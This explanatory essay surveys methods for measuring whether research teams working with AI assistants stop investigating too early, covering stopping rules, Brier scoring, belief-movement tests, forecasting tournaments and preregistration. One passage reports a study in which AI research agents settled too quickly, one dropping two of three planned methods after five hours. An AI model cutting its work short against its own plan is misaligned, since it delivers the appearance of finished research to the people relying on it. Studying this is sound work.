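# Measuring whether research teams using AI assistants reach conclusions too early

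## What it means to reach a conclusion too early

A research team reaches a conclusion too early when it settles on an answer with more confidence than its evidence supports, or when it stops investigating even though, given the evidence so far, further work would be worth the time and resources. The problem is much older than AI, but it has taken a new form since scientists began to work with AI assistants, meaning general AI models that people consult or direct, including agents that carry out long tasks. An assistant can offer a plausible explanation within minutes, while checking it may still take weeks. It is hard to measure whether teams with assistants settle too early, especially on open research questions, where nobody, including the study's organisers, knows the answer when work begins.

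Suppose an engineering team has eight weeks to find out why its robot arm strays from its intended path. On the third day, someone asks the AI assistant, which suggests that the arm's controller (the software that corrects its movements) reacts too slowly to changes in load. The assistant also writes a faster controller and code to simulate it, and the error drops in the simulation. By Friday the team has recorded the slow controller as the cause in its project log, and it spends the remaining seven weeks refining the new one. The team hasn't compared the sensor noise in the simulation with noise from the real sensors. It also hasn't tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one, so part of the improvement may come from an unfair comparison.

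The team is invented, but its two oversights come from a scenario in *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) about a controller proposed by AI. In that scenario, the team stops before hardware testing, checks the noise model against measurements, schedules tests on the real machine and records the question as deferred. The controller may turn out to be good in either version.

### Four meanings of "premature"

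The Friday entry is a declared conclusion, which is the dated point when a team says it has an answer and stops treating the question as open. It could be premature in four ways.

The team may be more confident than its evidence justifies. If its members would give the slow controller a 95% probability, when a simulation with an unchecked noise model warrants 80% at most, they are overconfident even if they keep testing for another seven weeks.

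Alternatively, the team may have investigated too little, given how much effort further investigation would have taken. Recording the output of the real sensors for an afternoon takes far less time than building on the wrong cause for seven weeks. A team can make this mistake even when its confidence is exactly right, as when members correctly judge that they are "about 80%" sure but stop investigating when they should have continued.

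A team can also miss the right answer because it never makes the list of candidates, and this failure is harder to see from inside the team. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery in a chain of hypotheses* (2026) illustrates this with AI systems that work as scientists, proposing equations for an unknown law and choosing what to measure next. The failure can occur even when a system follows the sound habits of preferring simple equations and measuring where the leading candidates disagree. If the early data miss a narrow peak, the leading candidates are all smooth curves that agree across the unmeasured gap, so the system has no reason to measure there. The model Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all ten trials where it spread its measurements over at least three positions, so its weakness was almost entirely in choosing where to measure rather than in revising its equations.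 That was a controlled problem with three variables and no human team, but the robot engineers could make the same mistake by carefully testing three causes that the assistant listed when the fault is in a sensor it left out. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, makes a similar point about literature reviews, where the researcher has to check whether the system overlooks conflicting evidence.

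Finally, a team may fail to reopen the question. For example, hardware tests in week five might show that the arm strays just as badly when it carries nothing, which a slow response to load cannot explain. If the engineers dismiss this as a bad run and carry on, they make a mistake in week five, even if their entry in week one was entirely reasonable, and that mistake cannot be found in a record that ends in week one.

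### When stopping is right

Every inquiry ends somewhere short of certainty, so any measure of prematurity needs an account of when a team ought to stop. The standard one goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s: continue while the expected gain from more evidence exceeds its cost. Write L for the cost of a wrong answer, c for the cost of a test, p for the chance of being right if the team stops now, and q for the chance of being right after the test. The team should run the test if

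(q − p) × L > c.

Suppose a team is choosing between two rival explanations, and a test picks out the true one 90% of the time, whichever it is. If the team follows the test result, it will be right 90% of the time, whatever its chance of being right beforehand. Suppose also that a wrong answer means a loss of 100 and running the test means a loss of 5. If the team starts with an 80% chance of being right, the test reduces the expected loss from error from 20 to 10. This gain of 10 is more than the 5 lost by testing, so the team should continue. If the team starts at 88%, the gain is only 2, so it should stop. The break-even point is 85%.

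In its restatement of Wald's problem, *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) treats the cost of earlier information as sunk. The decision-maker gathers more information while their beliefs are in a middle range, and acts at once if their beliefs are extreme or more information costs too much. The date of a conclusion therefore does not determine whether it was too early.

A test also has to be capable of changing the team's answer. A test that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing by itself to a team that is 80% confident the slow controller is the cause, because even an unfavourable result would leave that the likelier cause, at about 57%. But two unfavourable results from independent tests of that quality would make another cause likelier. A team that ran both tests and changed its answer only if both were unfavourable would be right about 86% of the time, a gain of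 roughly 6 points. If each test counts as a loss of 2 points, running both is worthwhile. A team that considers only the next test would stop too soon and believe it had followed the rule.

A deeper difficulty is that the team estimates p itself. Suppose the evidence warrants 80% but the engineers feel 95% sure. The test that is right nine times in ten could not change their minds, so they judge it worth nothing and stop, when it was actually worth 10. Their overconfidence leads them to investigate too little, though they would call their decision rational.

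An assistant can make further testing more or less worthwhile. If it cuts the cost of the bench test from 5 to 1, the team at 88% should run it, since the gain of 2 exceeds the cost. But suppose instead that the assistant reads two years of maintenance logs in an hour and finds sound evidence that lifts the team from 80% to 88% on its second day. The bench test still costs 5 but would now gain only 2, so the team is right to stop in week one. Someone who counted only days or tests could not tell this team from the careless one.

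Economists have found the same ambiguity in formal models. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models innovation in fields such as drug discovery as a costly search in several stages. In this model, better AI predictions can increase or decrease the demand for later testing, depending on the type of innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), Agrawal and colleagues describe conditions under which better predictions shorten the search and make success more likely, but they warn that these gains may not arrive without heavy investment in testing capacity.

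### Closure in psychology and medicine

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, which varies between people and with the situation. Its two parts are urgency, or "seizing", which is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and permanence, or "freezing", which is the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. Kruglanski and Webster point out that both imply people process less information. On the robot team, seizing would account for the log entry on Friday and freezing for the shrug in week five. The supporting evidence comes from impression formation, stereotyping, persuasion and group decisions, so applying it to a two-month research project takes some guesswork. It does suggest that teams will differ in their need for closure before anyone gives them an assistant, and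 that an approaching deadline might cause some of the early conclusions that people blame on the assistant.

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) traced the causes of 100 diagnostic errors, 90 of which involved injury, including 33 deaths. The most common single cause was premature closure, a physician's failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause. Because the study included only errors, and no quick diagnoses that proved correct, it can't be used to work out how often stopping early does harm. Medical writers also don't all use the term in the same way. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a scoping review, describes premature closure as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information, and doesn't mention neglected alternatives.

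Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which had a striking but misleading detail at the start or at the end. In one case, for example, the misleading detail was that a patient with cirrhosis of the liver had once had an operation for prostate cancer. On a scale where 1 is a fully correct diagnosis, the students averaged 0.27 without a misleading detail, 0.17 with one at the end and 0.11 with one at the start. The early detail also made them read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49.

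Al Essa and colleagues regard this lost reading time as the first direct measurement of premature closure. They concede that students who were only looking for confirmation might also speed up, and that the study's instructions, which urged speed and praised first impressions, may have enlarged the effect. The late detail lowered accuracy with no clear change in reading time, so students can reach wrong answers without cutting their inquiry short.

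An assistant that volunteers an explanation in the first week is like a colleague who hands over a patient already diagnosed. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* reports a randomised trial of that situation using a patient simulator. Participants who received a diagnosis in advance rarely probed it and asked fewer questions about the patient's history, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. Those given a wrong diagnosis were substantially likely to reach a wrong final diagnosis. Asking fewer questions after a correct diagnosis may simply be efficient, and measures of prematurity differ in how they treat answers that are early but correct.

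### How scientists use assistants now

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech released a survey of scientists in September 2026. Nearly half of the respondents use AI every day, and they report saving almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that, of 637 scientists in the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

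These are self-reports from people in online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented in them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the survey team also did not examine how good the waiting hypotheses are.

A backlog of untested ideas can lead scientists to stop testing each one sooner, even though a scientist with forty of them has plainly not settled on one. A week at the bench spent double-checking one answer delays work on another hypothesis, and the stopping rule justifies stopping earlier when further testing holds up more of the other work. Gamble reports that about half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which might narrow the range of alternatives before an inquiry has properly begun.

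*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics on a plan for researchers. When these scientists explored new directions, they often asked the assistant to propose what to investigate, and 68% of them used it to develop research ideas, by OpenAI's count. On average, they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of requests. The other two-thirds are hard to interpret, because the chat log would look the same whether a scientist accepted the answer whole or tested it in the laboratory.

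Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how confidence could outgrow evidence in such exchanges. A researcher suggests a tentative premise, the assistant elaborates on it, and the researcher treats the elaboration as established in the next prompt. Over a long conversation, a published finding, the researcher's reading of it and the assistant's suggestion can merge until nobody can tell them apart. The researcher's trust in the assistant may also not match its ability on the task. The authors acknowledge that the experiments behind the first mechanism concerned interpersonal advice. They also describe an opposite failure, in which the assistant produces a large number of alternatives and the researcher has no basis for choosing among them. Their article is an argument without new data, and they end it by calling for controlled experiments and longitudinal work.

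### Five views on measurement

Randomisation means that chance decides who receives what, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Here, an organiser would draw lots to decide which teams get an AI assistant. The teams that work without it, or with a different one, are the control group, and their results indicate what would have happened anyway. A longitudinal study measures the same people or teams repeatedly over weeks or months, long enough for confidence to change and for teams to reopen a question. Experiments on AI advice often last a single session. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which access to advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Single-session experiments can't show whether such effects grow or fade over weeks.

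None of these studies followed research teams from a first hunch to a declared conclusion and beyond, and there are five views on how to do so. The first is to have teams record dated probabilities for statements that can be checked later, then score these forecasts against what happens. The second is to fix a point of comparison in advance, either the team's own plan or an existing answer that the organisers withhold. The third is to study the reasoning itself as the inquiry unfolds, noting which alternatives a team keeps open and what makes it reopen a question. The fourth is to randomise access to the assistant to measure its effects. Finally, sceptics would replace long controlled comparisons with other designs, arguing that assistants change during the study and control participants may use one anyway.

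## The case for scoring dated forecasts against later outcomes

Forecasting researchers have an established way to test whether people were overconfident. They ask for a probability, record the date, wait until the outcome is known and compute a score. Applied to research teams, this method does not require an observer to watch the team or an expert to judge the quality of its arguments. If teams that say they are 95% sure in the first week turn out to be right 80% of the time, they were overconfident as a group.

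*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these tournaments as "level-playing-field competitions" that reveal which individuals, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics. A comparison between teams with and without an AI assistant needs the same fairness, because an assistant can make a weak conclusion read well, and a judge who sees only the final write-up may reward the prose. Scoring dated probabilities against outcomes avoids this problem because the prose has no effect on the score.

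Scoring dated forecasts against later outcomes mainly detects overconfidence. A team that correctly estimates its chances of being right but stops investigating too soon will still score well, so catching that mistake requires another measure, such as a stopping rule the team sets in advance.

### Turning a research question into checkable statements

"Why does the robot arm stray from its path?" has no date and no agreed test, so nobody can score a forecast of the answer as it stands. The organisers have to derive statements from it that will come out true or false. In the tournament that Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, each question page named the source that would settle the question, the value or event that would count, and the timing. For the robot team and its eight-week project, a set of statements might look like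 this:

| Statement | What settles it |
|---|---|
| With nothing in the gripper, the arm's average path error is less than half its error at full load. | Bench test in week nine |
| The real sensors are at least twice as noisy as the simulated ones. | One-hour recording in week nine |
| After ten hours of tuning, the old controller comes within 10% of the new one's path error on the real arm. | Tuning and test by an outside engineer in week nine |
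| The main cause is missing from the list of causes that the team wrote in week one. | Report of an outside engineer who replaces parts one at a time, in week ten |
| Six months later, the maintenance log still gives the slow controller as the main cause. | The log on a named date |

The no-load statement tests the favoured explanation. If a slow response to load causes the error, removing the load should remove most of the error, so a team that is 95% sure the slow controller is the cause should also give this statement a high probability. A team that gives it 55% has contradicted itself, and the organisers can see this long before the bench test. For the statement about the missing cause, teams have to estimate how likely it is that they have overlooked the real cause, a question they may never have asked themselves.

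The organisers should run the tests themselves for every team after the project ends. If they leave testing to the teams, the ones that stop earliest will never produce results, and the study will lose the cases it most needs.

Adding statements provides less evidence than it seems to, because their outcomes can be related. All five statements in the table, for example, depend on what is wrong with one arm. Twenty teams working on the same fault would also tend to be right or wrong together, so a study needs many separate research questions as well as many teams.

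### How the Brier score works

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 if the statement is true and 0.9025 if it is false. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 or 0.64. Lower scores are better, so the 95% forecast does slightly better than the 80% forecast if the statement is true and much worse if it is false.

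The score rewards honesty. Write q for the probability that the evidence warrants and f for the one the team states. The expected score is then

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The team can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when the team states the probability its evidence warrants. A team that says 95% when its evidence warrants 80% can expect to score 0.1825 instead of 0.16. Overconfidence therefore adds 0.0225 to its expected score, which is small compared with the gap between the 0.0025 it scores if the event happens and the 0.9025 it scores if the event doesn't.

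Over many forecasts, the average score splits into parts. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, group together all forecasts with the same stated probability. For group k, let f_k be that probability, n_k the number of forecasts and o_k the share that came true. With N forecasts in all and an overall share o of true statements,

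Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is calibration error, the gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which is large when a team gives high probabilities to statements that prove true and low ones to those that prove false. (Mellers and colleagues call it resolution, a word forecasters also use for the event that settles a question.) The last term depends only on the questions.

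A team might give 90% to ten statements, of which seven prove true, and 30% to ten others, of which three prove true. Its calibration error is 0.02, all from the overconfident 90% group. Its discrimination is 0.04 and the uncertainty term is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23. A second team that answers 50% to all twenty is perfectly calibrated but does not separate true statements from false ones, and it scores 0.25. The overconfident team has the better score, since lower is better. A study of premature conclusions that published only average Brier scores could therefore report that assistants help while missing that they make people too sure. It has to report calibration separately, along with the direction of the error, because squaring hides whether the team was overconfident or underconfident.

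### Scoring a forecast over its whole life

A single score at the end would miss most of what happens over weeks, so tournament organisers score forecasts every day. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure in which a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, each day gets its own Brier score, and the question's score is the average of the daily scores.

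In a hypothetical case, two robotics teams spend eight weeks forecasting whether a statement is true, and it proves false. One team says 95% for five weeks and then, after a bad test, 10% for the last three. The other says 60% for five weeks and then 10%. Their final forecasts both score 0.01, but averaged over the eight weeks, the first team scores about 0.57 and the second about 0.23. A team that kept its original forecast for another two weeks after the bad test would have a higher, and so worse, average, which means the time average also penalizes some failures to reopen a question.

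Scoring dated forecasts does not penalize speed in itself. If a team's assistant finds sound evidence in the maintenance logs on the second day, the team gains by raising its forecast at once, because every remaining day is then scored on the better forecast. This is an advantage over measures that treat any early answer as suspect.

An unchanged forecast is harder to interpret, because a team that has stopped investigating and a team that keeps testing but finds no reason to change its mind will both keep reporting the same number. Atanasov and colleagues could partly distinguish the two because their forecasters updated whenever they liked, and some logged in only to re-enter the same number. Those who did so more often were less accurate. A study that requires a forecast from every team each Friday couldn't make this distinction, because both kinds of team would have to re-enter their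 number.

### How far beliefs should move

Scores compare a forecast with the truth. Another approach examines how the forecast changed before the truth was known. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the truth is eventually revealed, total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty.

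In a simple example, a team starts with a forecast of 0.5, where uncertainty is 0.25. It then receives one piece of evidence that warrants 0.8, and later learns the truth. The table shows the movement for a timid, an accurate and an overconfident response to that evidence.

| Stated after the evidence | First movement | Last movement if right (80% of cases) | Last movement if wrong (20%) | Expected total |
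|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.385 |

Only the accurate response matches the initial 0.25. The overconfident team moves too far at first and has to move all the way back one time in five.

Movement in a single team's forecasts cannot establish that the team is overconfident. Four times out of five, the overconfident team in the table turns out to be right, and its total movement is then 0.205, less than an accurate team should expect. When it is wrong, the total is 1.105, which is still too low to be suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that for someone starting at 0.5, movement becomes suspicious at the usual 5% level only at about 1.31, and the limit they can prove is higher, at just under 2.07. Too little movement in one sequence of forecasts proves nothing. They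 give the example of a politician who wins if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. An observer's belief in his victory rightly rises a little each day, and if no gaffe comes, it reaches certainty with almost no movement. The confidence of a research team waiting for a fault that never appears would rise in the same way.

The test works on averages over many questions. If teams consistently said they were 95% sure when the evidence justified only 80%, a study would need about forty independent questions to have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the overconfidence. Detecting milder errors takes more questions. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people treated evidence favouring an answer three to one as if it favoured that answer about 3.7 to one. The test detected this overreaction 10% of the time with 10 sequences of forecasts, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100.

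With only one forecast between the start and the known outcome, as in the table, the test amounts to counting how often confident forecasts fail. With regular forecasts, it can also detect people who keep swinging back and forth, whom a calibration check can miss. Someone who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest result suggests may be perfectly calibrated and still change their forecasts far more than the evidence justifies.

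The test also can't show whether a team overreacted to an assistant's first suggestion at the time it arrives. A jump from 0.5 to 0.95 produces movement of 0.2025 and reduces uncertainty by the same amount, regardless of the evidence. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction only when later evidence or the outcome moves the forecast back. A team that jumps to 95% in week one and never revises its forecast will pass the test until the question resolves.

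Careless reporting can do the opposite and make sensible teams look erratic. Random error in each stated probability adds twice the error's variance to the expected excess at every step. If a team's weekly figure is typically off by ten percentage points because a different member fills in the form each time, the error adds 0.16 over eight steps, more than the 0.135 excess of the overconfident team in the table. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, makes the same point about rational agents whose stated beliefs are noisy. Organisers can reduce the noise by asking every member privately and taking the median.

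Pooling different kinds of evidence can also hide errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. On a research team, a plausible paragraph from an assistant would usually be weak evidence and a hardware test strong evidence. If forecasts move too much after the paragraph and too little after the test, the errors could cancel out and the average response would seem about right. The organisers should therefore record what prompted each change in a forecast and test the responses to weak and strong evidence separately.

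### What the tournaments found about early certainty

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers estimated the chances of political events around the world, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a given date. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years. The data predate current AI assistants.

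During those two years, which included 199 questions, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, or in teams that shared information on a website. They also randomised training. The more effective version took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the 60 best performers formed five elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters.

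Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes of a question, so their scores run from 0 to 2. The scores here are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used above. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.23 in a question's first week and 0.13 in its last. Trained teams went from 0.20 to 0.08, and superforecasters from about 0.13 to 0.04. Superforecasters also averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. They were not chosen at random, so their lead reflects selection as well as the effect of working together.

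The finding closest to a premature conclusion is that forecasters who said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of updating. Forecasting researchers hope to measure this in research teams, but measuring it well took tens of thousands of forecasts. Results from a small sample can mislead. For example, one question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates over the following weeks. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people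 working alone.

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 forecasters from the same project revised their estimates on 481 questions over four years. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were more accurate, averaging 0.146 on the halved scale, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. About 85% of that gap came from discrimination and 15% from calibration. The better forecasters mostly knew more about which events would happen. This again shows why a study of overconfidence can't rely on the overall score.

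Telling research teams to update in small steps would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change made smaller, accuracy fell. Small updaters did well largely because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved as they went. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold where news comes rarely and in large pieces, as in clinical drug trials. Much laboratory work is like that, so a team that jumps from 40% to 90% after a decisive experiment may be doing the right thing.

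Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the project's data on 3,408 forecasters and 291 events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, so the excess looks like a lasting trait. Yet Atanasov and colleagues found that 65% of forecasters would have had a better final score if their updates had been larger. Both results make sense if first forecasts are often too extreme. Someone who opens at 95% when 80% is warranted has stated little uncertainty, so any later correction counts as excess movement, and it may still be too small.

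### Forecasting with a machine's help

IARPA's next large contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether machine forecasts help people forecast. Benjamin and colleagues report an eight-month randomised trial with 1,085 users and 398 questions. Some users saw only historical data, some also saw a statistical model's forecast, and some could also adjust the model. The combined system was more accurate than a baseline with no machine forecasts, and skilled forecasters who saw the model's predictions did better than those who saw only the data. The trial shows that organisers can randomise machine help and keep people forecasting for most of a year. But its models mostly extended past trends in series such as interest rates or oil prices. They couldn't generate an explanation or arguments for it, which is how an AI assistant would be most likely to lead a team to a conclusion too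 early.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast six quantities, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. The forecasts were made in November 2023, about five weeks before the answers were known. One group consulted a GPT-4 Turbo assistant that was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model, but it was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

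The well-instructed assistant reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately bad one reduced them by 28%, a difference that chance could easily explain. One question strongly influenced the result. Without it, the reductions were 41% and 29%, so the well-instructed assistant helped more, as expected. Still, people did better with an assistant built to mislead them than with one that offered no forecasts. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly for a forecast on the migrant question, its answer was almost six times the true figure, so its users can't simply have copied it.

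The experiment predates current AI models and lasted one session. It also left the central question open, because participants gave single numbers for the six quantities, without probabilities. Their estimates may have improved while their confidence rose even faster. An experiment with current models would need to collect probabilities from participants every week.

More recent work has mostly studied models forecasting alone. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that leading models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but worse scores than a group of experts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.122 for the best model when it could see the crowd's forecast. Models have improved a great deal since then.

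Machines that forecast well create a new difficulty for this kind of study, because a busy team can ask its assistant for a probability and submit the answer as its own. The organisers would then be scoring the assistant. To prevent this, members should record their forecasts privately with the assistant closed. The organisers can also ask the assistant about the same statements and compare its forecasts with the team's. It is also a finding if a team's confidence closely follows the assistant's for eight weeks.

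### The part of a question that no statement covers

Critics can fairly object that the interesting part of an open question is the part nobody can yet put into a checkable statement. A physicist may care less about whether a measurement exceeds some threshold than about whether the theory behind the experiment is the right way to think. The forecasting researchers' best answer is that a conclusion commits a team to very little if it doesn't change what the team expects to observe. If the engineers really believe the slow controller explanation, they should expect particular results in bench tests, and those expectations can be scored even if "understanding the arm" cannot.

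That answer works well for a faulty robot but less well for a new theory, whose consequences may take years to work out. It also assumes that whoever writes the statements thinks of the right ones. If the fault lies in a sensor that neither the team nor the organisers suspect, the statement about a missing cause will show that everyone overlooked something, but there will be no forecast about the sensor. The list also gives teams ideas, since a team that reads "with nothing in the gripper" in week one has been given a good idea for an experiment. Every team reads the same list, so the comparison between those with and without an assistant remains fair, but all of them may investigate more thoroughly than they would have without the list.

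Regular forecasting may have the same effect even when the statements reveal nothing. People who must write down a forecast every Friday, and know that someone will score it, have a reason to reconsider their conclusions. The tournaments suggest that the effect could be substantial. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, and that practice also helped. If forecasting reduces some of the overconfidence it is supposed to detect, a study will underestimate how often ordinary teams settle too early. It may also underestimate the harm that assistants do, because the teams that most need a reminder to question their conclusions would get one every week.

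Tournament forecasters could see their results and rank throughout a season, which helps people learn but makes it harder to observe how they normally work. The organisers of a research study can reduce this problem by withholding all scores until the end. They can measure the remaining effect by randomly assigning half the teams to forecast every week and the other half to forecast only at the start and on the day they declare a conclusion. If the weekly forecasters are much better calibrated on that day, forecasting every week has changed their behaviour, and research groups would have a simple way to guard against premature conclusions.

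## The case for fixing the plan or the answer in advance

Scored forecasts can miss a well-calibrated team that stops investigating too soon. To catch that mistake, organisers need the team's judgement of how much investigation the question requires, made before the team has an answer to defend. A preregistration is a time-stamped record of this, in which researchers state their hypotheses, analyses and stopping rule before they see any results.

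### What a registered plan shows

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries. OSF Registries, which psychologists and other scientists use, holds over 100,000 (Vaccaro, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026). The main purpose of registration is to separate predictions from discoveries. A researcher who tries twelve analyses and reports the one that worked may sincerely believe she planned it all along, and a registered plan lets readers check whether she did.

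The robot team might have registered a plan that listed the controller, the sensors and the gearbox as possible causes. Under the plan, the team would tune both controllers for ten hours each, run them 60 times on the real arm, and name a cause only after testing all three possibilities. Friday's log entry would plainly be early by that standard, because the team had done none of this work.

A team can follow a poor plan to the end and get the wrong answer, or abandon it early and be right, so the plan alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Organisers can still use a plan or an answer fixed in advance to measure early stopping, in three ways. They can take the team's own stopping rule as the baseline and count earlier stops as departures from it. They can give the team a question that another group has already answered in a preregistered study, and keep that study's results under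 embargo. Or they can plant a known answer in simulated or altered data.

### How repeated looks at the data produce false findings

Suppose the new controller is no better than the old one. The team runs both on the real arm and tests the difference at the 5% level, so a single test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. But the team tests after every 20 runs and stops as soon as the result is significant, so each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests, the false-positive rate rises to 14.2%, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Five tests on entirely separate data would give a rate of about 23%, but here the rate is lower because each test reuses the earlier runs.

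| Looks at the data, each at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

The figure for ten looks comes from Klim McPherson's 1974 article, which the James Lind Library describes in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A hundred looks at the data would once have taken a great deal of effort, but an assistant that reruns the analysis after every batch makes them easy.

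The damage is worse when most ideas are wrong. If a laboratory tests 100 proposed improvements, of which 10 are real, and a single final test detects 80% of the real ones, it will announce 8 real improvements and 4 or 5 false ones. With five uncorrected looks at the data, it will announce about 13 false ones, so more than half of its announcements will be wrong even if it finds all 10 real improvements.

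Looking early is harmless if the team plans for it and requires stronger evidence at each look. *Sequential Analysis* gives a threshold of about 2.2% for each of three looks, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The O'Brien-Fleming correction is much stricter at the start. Its thresholds for three looks are about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%, so a team may stop at the first look only if the evidence is very strong. Newer methods let a team change when it looks, as long as it doesn't base the change on the results so far.

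Some statisticians don't think frequent looks are a problem. If a team starts from sound probabilities and updates them correctly, it can look after every run, and a conclusion whose probability reaches 95% will be right 95% of the time. The thresholds protect teams whose probabilities are less sound, including any team that thinks a result significant at the 5% level has a 95% chance of being right.

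### Counting early stops against the team's own plan

Organisers can use the team's own stopping rule as the baseline and compare it with the work the team had done by the day it declared a conclusion. They can do this for open questions because nobody has to know the right answer.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) came close to this comparison with AI agents working alone. The researchers gave each agent a research question from an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 in credit for using the AI model. Because agents had settled too quickly in trial runs, the researchers told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent, which studied the personas that language models adopt, planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. After five hours, the first method had given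 some basic positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. Five hours was early relative to the agent's plan, since it had used only 12% of its planned time and tried one of the three methods.

These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, and there were only two main runs. Human researchers also depart from their plans, so often that a simple count of deviations would mean little. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found only two with no deviations. Another 24 had at least one deviation that their papers did not fully disclose. Peter Clayson's team found that 15 of 92 published brain-wave studies fully kept to their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*.

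Most of these departures have nothing to do with stopping early. In the sample that Claesen and colleagues examined, 11 studies departed from the planned number of participants. Seven had more than planned, two had fewer, and the other two had more or fewer depending on which data the researchers excluded. One team planned to test 80 children and recruited an extra one by mistake. A count of every deviation would mostly consist of extra work and changes of analysis, so organisers should count only planned work that the team had left undone when it declared its conclusion.

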